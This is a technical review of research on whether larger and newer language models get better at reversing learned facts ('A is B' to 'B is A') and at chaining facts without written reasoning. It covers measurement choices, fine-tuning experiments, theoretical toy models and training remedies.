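# Whether larger and newer language models get better at reversing and chaining the facts they have learned

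## What is the gap, and what would count as shrinking?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many facts from their training text. But a model that has learned a fact in one order often cannot recall it in the other, and a model that has learned two connected facts often cannot combine them unless it writes out the step in between. Researchers documented both failures in 2022 and 2023, and have since tried to find out whether they go away in larger and newer models. The answer depends partly on the models and partly on what researchers measure.

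In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and found that the models could not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" Both the composer and the piece are invented, so the models could not have learned the answer from other text. A direct question follows the order of the training text ("What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?"), while a reverse question gives the second entity and asks for the first.

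*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of combining facts with the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing it takes two steps, from the song to Stevie Wonder and from Stevie Wonder to his mother, Lula. Researchers call each step a hop, the full question a two-hop question, and the unstated middle item (Stevie Wonder) the bridge entity. Multi-hop questions can have more than two hops.

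### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model consists mostly of numbers, its parameters or weights: about a billion in a small model, several hundred billion in a large one. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, write the aim as maximising a sum of log-probabilities, which for a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on comes to

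log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Every term in the training loss scores a prediction of later text from earlier text. If a name *a* always comes before a description *b*, training raises p(b | a), the probability of the description given the name, but doesn't necessarily raise p(a | b). Bayes' rule relates the two probabilities, but the loss doesn't force a network's predictions to obey it. Similarly, for two hops, training on one text about "Superstition" and another about Stevie Wonder's family rewards the model for completing each text, but not for going straight from the song to Wonder's mother, Lula.

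A model has to retrieve a fact learned this way from its weights. A user can also supply the fact in the prompt, along with the question. Models then usually make both inferences. Given "A is B", they can go from B back to A, and given the facts about the song and the singer, they can name the mother. The two failures therefore concern facts that a model must retrieve from its weights, and they do not show that it cannot reverse or chain facts at all.

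Models reverse facts much better when the facts are in the prompt than when they were learned in training. Berglund and colleagues put their invented statements into the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model they tested in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and even the smallest reversed at least 97% of them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same set of fictional celebrities both in the prompt and through fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a small body of new text. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect on reversals. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero because it always preferred the names that had served as answers during training. The model also did much better with the prompt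 on syllogisms, which chain two premises, though it scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning.

Models don't always chain facts reliably, even when the facts are in the prompt. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports that adding a single distracting chain of facts to the prompt halved the probability that LLaMA2-7B, a fairly small Meta model, gave to the right two-hop answer. More recent models can handle much more. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a look-up table for every hop. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

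It also matters whether the model may write before it answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model may be allowed to write first that the performer is John Lennon and that his spouse is Yoko Ono, or it may have to reply "Yoko Ono" at once. The written steps are a chain of thought (CoT), and a no-CoT test forbids them. Reasoning models write these steps by default, sometimes hidden from the user. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "thinking" for both prompted and built-in chains of thought. Latent reasoning is what the model does internally before it writes any steps or an answer. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the bridge entity is in its context and only one look-up remains, so a good score with chain of thought is weak evidence about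 latent ability.

### Measuring the two gaps

The reversal gap is a difference between two accuracies:

reversal gap = accuracy on direct questions − accuracy on reverse questions

Lv and colleagues measure the gap as the score on direct questions minus the score on reverse ones. This can mislead, because the gap is zero both for a model that gets every question wrong and for one that gets every question right. The gap may well widen before it narrows as models improve. It also depends on the kind of answer required. When Lv and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-2B to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token, it scored 72% on direct questions and 88% on reverse ones, a gap of minus 16 points. The direct questions required long descriptions, while the reverse ones required short names, which are easier to get exactly right.

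A fair reverse question also has to invert the relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task as getting from B to A under the inverse relation R⁻¹, after learning that A stands in relation R to B. For example, "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" reverses to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise". A model that only swapped the names would produce a false statement.

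A wrong answer may also mean that the model never had the fact. Calderon and colleagues test for this by giving the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. They count a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task are correct, and as known only if the model clears the same threshold on all four of the fact's ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse. If the model fails a reverse question about an encoded fact, that points to trouble with retrieval rather than a missing fact.

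For two-hop questions the standard measure is the compositionality gap, a term that Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, define it as the proportion of questions on which a model gets both single hops right and the combined question wrong. Their charts, however, show a relative version, which divides by the number of questions with both hops right. Write K for the share of all questions whose two single facts the model knows, and C for the share on which it knows both facts and also answers the combined question. Then

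compositionality gap, as a share of all questions = K − C

compositionality gap, as a share of questions with both facts known = (K − C) / K

latent composability = C / K, without chain of thought

The last term comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024). In a no-CoT test, the term equals one minus the relative gap.

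An invented example shows how much the choice matters. We assume for now that each model knows the two facts independently, so K is the product of the single accuracies. We also assume that a model answers a combined question correctly only if it knows both facts.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| First fact known | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Second fact known | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Both known (K) | 0.72 | 0.93 |
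| Two-hop question answered (C) | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Shortfall (K − C) | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Share composed (C / K) | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Two-hop accuracy has risen by 20 points, while the shortfall has stayed near 0.36 and the share composed has risen from 0.50 to 0.60. Whether the gap has shrunk depends on which measure is used. The shortfall reflects how much a model would gain from writing out its steps. With near-perfect written reasoning each model would score about K, so that gain is still some 36 points. The share composed reflects how reliably a model combines what it knows, and this has improved modestly. The second measure seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether models are getting better at chaining facts, but a good part of the rise in raw accuracy comes from knowing more single facts.

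The independence assumption is probably false, since a model that knows a famous song is likely to know about its singer. Without it, K could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.93 to 0.95 for the larger one. The share composed would then be 0.45 to 0.51 for the small model and 0.59 to 0.60 for the larger one. The larger model still ranks higher, but with closer figures it might not. Counting the cases directly is safer. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) does this by looking only at instances where a model has answered both single questions correctly.

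Even a direct count can be unfair to the larger model, because it includes the more obscure facts that only the larger model knows. Suppose both models know the single facts for 0.72 of all questions, and the larger model also knows them for another 0.21. If the larger model composes 0.48 of all questions from the shared group and 0.08 from the rest, it succeeds on 67% of the shared questions but 60% of all those whose facts it knows. Two models are therefore best compared on questions whose single facts both of them know.

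Real tests are often small as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got 19 or 20 of the first hops right and 19 or 20 of the second hops, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. The models typically went wrong by stopping at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Rephrasing the combined questions raised the score of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 12 to 14. The improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 in the invented example would also be two questions on a test of that size.

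### Scale and generation

"Larger" refers to scale, meaning parameter count or training compute within one family of models, where the developer has kept most other things the same. "Newer" refers to the succession of released models, which also differ in their data, training methods and sometimes architecture. Khandelwal and Pavlick mainly tested scale by comparing Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the relative gap fell from 72% to 39% across that range. Such comparisons rarely isolate scale completely. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion models, but Meta had also trained the larger one to follow instructions, which may have affected the result.

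Comparisons between model generations are harder to interpret, and newer models do not always do better. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4 did better at latent multi-hop questions than its successor, Opus 4.5. In September 2026 Subramani reported a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI models. Size may not be the main reason. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that the machine-learning researcher Raschka discusses as looped transformers. According to the technology site Sify, such a model passes its internal representations through the same layers several times, which adds steps of computation without adding weights. If that is what helped Astra, its score is little evidence of how a bigger model of the older design would do.

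### What can pass for progress

Reverse accuracy can rise because the training data contain more reverse statements. Berglund and colleagues point out that large training sets often give the same information in several orders, which may hide a model's failure to reverse facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that improve reversal and found that they worked only when the model had to predict the source entity, the A in "A is B". Its measurements suggest that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. Such a model can answer in both directions without having inferred either fact from the other. Researchers can rule this out by teaching models invented facts in a single order, but this is less realistic. Balesni and colleagues warn of "spurious failures" in artificial set-ups that differ from the way developers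 train frontier models.

Two-hop accuracy has a similar problem, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because the actress and the country appear together in its training text, without recalling that she was born in 1984.

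Guessing can also raise a model's score. If a model answers a share s of the questions by composing facts and guesses right on a fraction g of the others, its observed score is s + (1 − s)g. With s at 0.50 and g at 0.20, the score is 0.60, so better guessing alone could produce the improvement in the invented example. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

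Hidden reasoning is a concern mainly with recent commercial models, which may write out reasoning that the tester never sees. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt still allows a small chance that unreported reasoning inflated the scores. Subramani could check more directly because OpenAI's interface reported the number of reasoning tokens, which was zero on all 540 samples from each model. Astra also got some of the hardest questions wrong, which would be surprising if it were writing out the steps in hidden text.

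## Do larger models learn the reverse of a newly taught fact?

Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction have almost completely failed to reverse invented facts that they learned in only one order. This holds at every size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Some changes to the training text or training objective greatly improve reversal at the same model size.

### The original fine-tuning experiments

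Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random. In one set of 30 facts the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"), and in another set of 30 the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the same order, making 900 short documents per set. The training data also contained 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements tend to appear both ways.

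They then fine-tuned GPT-3 and tested it with wordings that had not appeared in training. When the questions followed the order of training, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name for 96.7% of description-first facts and the right description for 50.0% of name-first facts. When the questions reversed that order, it scored 0.1% and 0.0% respectively. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have been right 3.3% of the time.

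An exact-match score could miss cases where the right name becomes more likely but still isn't the model's top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the fine-tuning data. The table shows averages over three runs at each model size. Values closer to zero mean the name is more likely.

| GPT-3 size | Right name | Random name | Difference | Lowest p-value (t-test) |
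|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | −0.52 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | −0.57 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | −0.77 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | −0.20 | 0.62 |

The right name was no more likely than the random one at any model size. It was slightly less likely in 11 of the 12 runs, although no single difference was statistically significant. This small deficit would make sense if some of the random names were ones that the model had learned to give after a description. The test is not very sensitive, because each run used only 30 names, and even differences of nearly a factor of 2.7 in probability were not significant. It cannot rule out that the models weakly learned the reverse fact, but there is no sign that any such effect grows as the model gets 500 times larger.

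Reverse accuracy also stayed near zero for every combination of learning rate and batch size that the team tried on the smallest GPT-3 and on Llama-7B. It remained near zero when they enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 examples to 40,000.

Another of their experiments used instructions instead of facts. The researchers wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training text put the question first ("Answer this question with this answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, to show the model how to follow the instruction. The researchers tested the models on the other 100 pairs. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above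 80% after question-first training and below 7% after answer-first training. The few correct answers after answer-first training were probably lucky guesses, since the answers in the training data were related in meaning to the questions. Both versions ask for the same behaviour, so word order explains nearly all of the difference.

### The same asymmetry in pretraining

Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents is a poor imitation of pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast and varied body of text. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) studied pretraining itself, using influence functions to estimate how much a given training passage affects the probability that a model assigns to a chosen output. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", they looked for the passages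 that contributed most to the probability of the name alone. These passages consistently contained both the name and a phrase like "first President of the United States", with the phrase before the name.

In the larger models, the wording of the influential passages varied substantially, but the order stayed the same. Larger models therefore seem to generalise better across phrasings without generalising across orders. The method relies on a series of approximations, and the models were private, so other researchers could not repeat the analysis on them. Still, the analysis supports the same conclusion as the fine-tuning experiments, using a quite different method.

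### Newer models

The experiments in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* give little sign that newer models generalise better than GPT-3 and Llama-1 from the same training. They include three recent autoregressive models, which predict text from left to right. After fine-tuning on T-REx, a collection of facts about entities and their relations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.3% in the trained direction and 2.8% in reverse, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 89.8% and 2.3%, and Qwen-3.5-4B scored 100.0% and 0.0%.

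The same models also learned pairs of celebrities and their parents, in one direction or the other. Five of the six reverse scores were between 0.5% and 6.9%. The sixth was 15.9%, for Llama-3.1-8B trained in the parent-to-child direction. The reverse question then asks for a celebrity's parent, which Llama may well have known from pretraining.

Qwen-3.5-4B is the newest of the three models and was trained to reason, but the test limited output to 32 tokens, which left little room for written steps. It is also the smallest, so the comparison shows the effect of model generation more than scale. All three are much smaller than the frontier systems of 2026, and a one-order fine-tuning test on one of those systems would be more informative than another test at 8 billion parameters.

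Models do seem to reverse what they have learned in some conditions. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund's invented celebrities. After name-first training, the models scored between 0.3% and 3.9% on open questions that gave the description and asked for the name. The larger versions did a little better than the smaller ones (2.2% against 0.3% for Llama 2, and 3.9% against 0.3% for Vicuna), but the scoring gave credit for partly correct names, and these figures are about what guessing would produce. When the same questions offered four names to choose from, the scores rose to between 64.8% and 78.3%.

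Multiple choice did not help with description-first facts. When an open question gave the description and asked for the name, which is the trained direction, the models answered correctly 85% to 94% of the time. When they had to pick the name from four options, they were right only 22% to 31% of the time, and chance is 25%. Lin and colleagues explain both results by a bias towards starting from names. When they asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in at least 70% of cases. If the training text put names first, a model can recall the description that goes with each name on offer and compare it with the question, which requires no reversal. If the training text put descriptions first, starting from a name does not help the model recall the description. Llama-3-70B, which is five to ten times larger, showed the same pattern.

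### Why a larger model need not do better

The reason is easiest to see in a toy model, a simplified version of one that Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. Each entity is a single token x with a fixed vector e_x of length 1 and dimension d. The model has one matrix of weights, W, and scores a possible next token y after the input x by

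s(y | x) = e_yᵀ W e_x

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the training text contains A followed by B. One step of gradient descent on the loss −log p(B | A), with step size η, changes the weights by

ΔW = η (e_B − m) e_Aᵀ, where m = Σ p(v | A) e_v

The vector m is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The effect of this step on any other score is

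Δs(y | x) = η · [e_y · (e_B − m)] · [e_A · e_x]

For the trained question, x is A and y is B. The last bracket is exactly 1, and the one before it is close to 1 as long as the model still gives B a low probability, so the right answer's score rises by nearly the full step.

For the reverse question, the input is B, so the last bracket becomes the dot product of e_A and e_B. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of typical size 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. Only this small fraction of the update has any effect when B is the input, and it mostly changes the score of B itself. The change in the score of A, the right answer, is multiplied by the same dot product a second time, which leaves only about 1/d of a full step, or 0.001 for d = 1,000 and 0.0001 for d = 10,000. Larger models usually have wider internal vectors,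 so in the toy model, learning the fact in one direction changes the reverse answer less as size increases.

The same formula explains why training on some facts in both orders does not help the model reverse others. Training on C followed by D, and on D followed by C, changes W by terms that end in e_Cᵀ or e_Dᵀ. These terms barely affect the output when the input is B, so the model learns both directions for that pair but no general rule for reversing facts.

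Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a training set that contains every pair in both orders except one. Write L for the loss on the training pairs and L_rev for the loss on the missing reverse pair. With high probability, at every time t during training,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if d is large enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, training could cut the loss on the known pairs to a thousandth of its starting value, and the loss on the missing pair would still be at least 93% of where it began. The proof asks for a very large d, but in their experiments a dimension on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size was enough. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned the training sequences almost perfectly and did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing ones.

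### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model has fixed vectors, one layer, one token per entity and no words for the relation. A real network adjusts its vectors as it learns, so A and B need not stay perpendicular, and it has many layers in which a more general procedure could form. It also has a great deal of knowledge from pretraining, including that husbands have wives. The calculation shows that ordinary training on "A is B" gives almost no direct push towards "B is A", but it does not rule out a network learning to make the step. Berglund and colleagues also accept that a model might in principle learn to store such facts symmetrically, although they call the gradient update "myopic" because it serves only the current prediction.

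There is evidence that transformers can learn the reverse of a fact under special conditions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, gave every entity and relation its own trainable vector with no name attached. They trained GPT-2-style models on facts in both orders for one group of entities and in a single order for another, then tested the missing order. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.975. More data helped. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 with 2,500 entities in the first group and were all about 0.95 with 50,000. Depth made little difference, and a single layer did about as well as 18.

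Wang and Sun's results are much better than those of Zhu and colleagues, who also used one token per entity. Wang and Sun used far more pairs and trained for three million steps, which may explain the difference. But the number of examples cannot be the only factor. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 39,800 sequences, nearly all from facts that appeared in both directions, and with next-token prediction the model still scored close to zero on the missing reversals.

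The success also disappeared when Wang and Sun gave the entities names. They used 50,000 entities in the first group and made each name from two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers scored 0.0% on the missing reversals, whatever their depth. Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer's lower layers represent an entity one way when it reads the name, that its upper layers represent the entity another way when it is about to write the name, and that ordinary training doesn't link the two representations.

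### Changing the training text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the original texts and reversed copies of them together. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They made each copy by cutting the text into segments of random length, up to 25 tokens, and reversing the order of the segments while keeping the word order within each one. If the original mentions Tom Cruise and then his mother, the reversed copy mentions his mother first, so the model has to predict "Cruise" after her name.

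A model with 1.4 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion were both tested on facts about invented celebrities. The table gives their accuracy on questions that ask for those facts in reverse.

| Model size and fine-tuning text | Name-first facts | Description-first facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, ordinary | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.4 billion, with reversed segments | 96.3% | 70.7% |
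| 7 billion, with reversed segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

A fivefold increase in model size changed the reverse scores by less than three points, while adding the reversed text raised them by 66 points or more. The size of the segments matters, because a model that reads a name backwards does not learn to write it forwards. In a test with artificial code words, reversing the text word by word gave 95.8% for two-word names and 2.0% for five-word names, while keeping each name intact gave 100% for both.

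The method helped less in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens forwards and the same trillion reversed. The best reversed version named the celebrity child of a given parent 3.6% of the time at the first attempt, against 0.9% for ordinary training. It did worse on nine standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6% against 49.4%, but it had also seen only half as much distinct text.

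Training on a reversed copy also teaches a model only the associations that the copy contains. In a test on biographies of 100,000 invented people, models trained on reversed segments could give a person's full name about 99% of the time from all six biographical details, but at most 0.1% of the time from the date of birth alone. The name had always followed the full set of details in the reversed text, and the models had apparently associated it with the whole set.

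*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to improve reversal without training on reversed facts. It adds training data called the identity bridge, which links entities to themselves, as in "The name of Bob is Bob". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can still help because of the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find. As a simplified example, suppose a model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, along with the identity statements for Alice and Bob. The table shows the strength of each link.

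| | Input Alice | Input Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output Alice | 1 | x |
| Output Bob | 1 | 1 |

The unknown x is the reverse link, from Bob to Alice, which no training example sets directly. Ma and colleagues show that gradient descent in their one-layer model favours the weights with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is a rough measure of how complicated the matrix is. For this table the norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 if x is 1, when the two rows become identical, so this preference fills in the reverse link. Without the identity statements, the two 1s on the diagonal would be 0. The norm would then be 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the same preference would leave the reverse link empty. The full proof concerns the margin between right and wrong answers, and it assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are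 exact opposites, which can be only roughly true in real models.

In practice, plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples. Reverse accuracy rose from about zero to about 50% when they used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead and repeated each forward fact six times. The result is fragile, with accuracy close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights during training. The model also tended to learn the shortcut of repeating whatever name followed "the wife of". Even so, this one-billion-parameter model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly without ever having seen the husband's name lead to the wife's, which the 175-billion-parameter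 GPT-3 could not do.

### Changing the objective or the design

Masked diffusion models are language models trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. When trained on "A is B", they therefore sometimes have to predict A with B visible, which a left-to-right model never does. The experiments described earlier for Llama and Qwen, from *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, also included two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. After training on T-REx facts in one direction, these two scored 81.5% and 35.0% in reverse, compared with at most 2.8% for the left-to-right models of similar size. On celebrities and their parents, the diffusion models' reverse scores ranged from 43.7% to 54.0%.

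Completing "B is [blank]" differs from filling in "[blank] is B" because the blank is on the other side of B. The paper explains the transfer between the two tasks using a one-layer model, where B's contribution to the score of A is the product of a stored weight, which doesn't depend on position, and an attention weight, which does. Training on the forward sentence strengthens the stored weight, and the model can reuse it to answer the reverse question as long as it still attends to B. How well this works depends on how the model encodes position. With sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% when position was part of each token's vector, 43.1% with rotary encoding, which is now the usual method, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which adds a bias based on distance to the attention scores. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 0.0%.

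Masked training narrows the reversal gap without closing it. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) taught LLaDA-8B 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model then correctly answered 92.00% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" and 46.73% of those like "Who is B's child?", in line with the LLaDA results above. Wording also had a large effect. Accuracy was only 24.92% on another reverse question, "Whose parent is B?", and 24.45% on a rephrased direct question, "Whose child is A?". Some apparent failures to reverse may therefore be failures to handle unfamiliar phrasing. Masking whole names at once and adding 200 reversed pairs, along with 200 examples that taught the inverse relation, raised the two reverse scores only to 49.83% and 26.31%.

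Wang and Sun also changed the model's design, following the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in which a network predicts an internal representation instead of the next piece of text. The lower part of the model turns each name into a single vector. The upper part predicts the missing entity's vector, and is trained to bring its prediction closer to the right entity's vector than to those of the other entities in the same batch. An entity therefore has the same representation in the question and in the answer. This model learned to reverse facts about named entities in the setting where standard transformers had scored 0.0%.

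Making it bigger was of little use, and in one respect harmful. Accuracy fell as the model got deeper, and with 20 entities sharing each first name or surname, the deeper versions dropped almost to zero. Wang and Sun put this down to interference between similar names. Let α and β be the activations that two names produce in a hidden layer, and let g_a and g_b be the gradients for the entities a and b. A training step of size η on both entities changes the representation of a by

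Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α · β) g_b

If the two people share a surname, their activations overlap, α · β is large, and learning about one disturbs what the model stores about the other. These distortions build up from layer to layer. Widening the model from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only slightly. A special memory layer that keeps different names apart helped much more, although the two versions had nearly the same number of parameters in the part that reads names (61.1 million and 61.4 million). The design relies on knowing in advance where entities appear in the text and on every name belonging to exactly one entity, so it would need considerably more work before it could be used on ordinary text.

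### One fact or two entries?

Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, using models trained to fill in masked words. BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% on reversing invented celebrity facts. Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model about twelve times larger, reached 45.0% when fine-tuned to read a passage with words missing and then write out the complete version. Both fell to 0% when the training never hid the source entity. The models differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of size, but BERT-Large's small size clearly did not prevent it from reversing most of the facts.

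Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a fact was far from that of its reverse. In Gemma, the two were no more closely related than two facts about different things. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the vector difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between unrelated facts. For Gemma, it did no better than chance. BERT's reversals could be distinguished from unrelated facts, but not from other facts about the same entity. The tests therefore found no sign of an operation that reverses any fact, although a linear test could miss a more complicated one.

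This is compatible with the account of masked diffusion models, in which a direct and a reverse question share a stored weight, because that weight runs only from B to A. The link from A to B is a separate weight, and masked training strengthens both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. On either account, the model learns two links from one sentence. A larger network has room for more such links, but ordinary left-to-right training on "A is B" still trains only one of them.

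## Do models still name a celebrity's parent but not the parent's child?

In 2023, GPT-4 could name the parents of most celebrities, but it usually could not name the celebrity when given the parent. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the frontier models of 2026 in both directions, so it isn't clear whether they still have this problem. The best-known example, Tom Cruise and his mother, is no longer a useful test.

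### The original test

Experiments on invented facts don't show how models handle facts from pretraining, which may appear many times and in either order. Berglund and colleagues studied such facts by asking GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb in June 2023. GPT-4 identified the parent 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 celebrity-parent pairs.

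They then gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child. Because the model might name a sibling of the celebrity, they asked each question ten times, with a setting that let the answers vary, and counted the pair as a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. On average, 28% of its individual answers were correct.

The small difference between these two figures shows that asking GPT-4 again after a failure would rarely have helped. It named the celebrity in about 85% of attempts for a third of the pairs, and never for the rest. If its chance of success had been 28% on every attempt for every pair, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of the pairs (1 − 0.72¹⁰).

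Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and models from the Llama-1 family, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. They plot these scores without listing them, and don't discuss whether the gap narrows in larger Llama models. A trend would be hard to interpret because GPT-4 supplied the parent-child pairs. A larger Llama model can probably name more of these parents, which could widen the gap even if its ability to reverse facts stayed the same.

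*Examining the Reversal Curse on GPT models*, Gandhi's course project at the University of Pennsylvania, repeated the test on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo with the same celebrities and prompts. GPT-4 supplied 1,515 child-parent pairs this time, and both models again did much worse at naming the child than the parent.

### How much of the gap comes from the method?

Berglund and colleagues kept only the pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent, so its score on the direct question is 100% by construction. This selection creates a gap even where there is no real asymmetry. For example, a model might answer 79% of the questions correctly in each direction, with success in one direction independent of success in the other. On pairs selected because the model had named the parent, it would score 100% at naming the parent and 79% at naming the child.

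The published figures put limits on how much this matters. Two parents for each of 1,000 celebrities make 2,000 possible pairs, and 1,573 is 79% of 2,000. The results then look like this:

| | GPT-4 names the child | GPT-4 does not name the child |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 names the parent | about 519 | about 1,054 |
| GPT-4 does not name the parent | unknown | unknown |

The bottom row contains 427 pairs in total. GPT-4 had given no parent's name for these, so the researchers had nothing to ask about in reverse. Pairs that the model gets right in both directions don't affect the gap, which comes to

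reversal gap = (pairs with only the parent named − pairs with only the child named) / all pairs

If GPT-4 could not have named the child for any of the 427, the gap is 53 points. If it could have named the child for all of them, the gap is still 31 points. Selection therefore exaggerates the gap but cannot account for all of it. (The technology site The Decoder reported that GPT-4 could recall 519 of the facts in only one direction. Since 519 is 33% of 1,573, it is more likely to be the number that GPT-4 could recall in both.)

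These limits assume that the parents' names are right. GPT-4 supplied the names, and if it made one up, the reverse question has no correct answer. Gandhi calls this a major limitation of the method. But a great many names would have to be wrong to explain the result. If a fifth of them were wrong, GPT-4's success rate on the remaining pairs would rise only from 33% to 41%.

The scoring could also mark correct answers as wrong. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes*, criticise it for accepting only the celebrity on the list, even though the parent may have other children. Asking ten times helps only if the model varies its answer. For example, a model that always names Michael Jackson as Joe Jackson's child is right every time, but it would score zero if the celebrity on the list were Janet.

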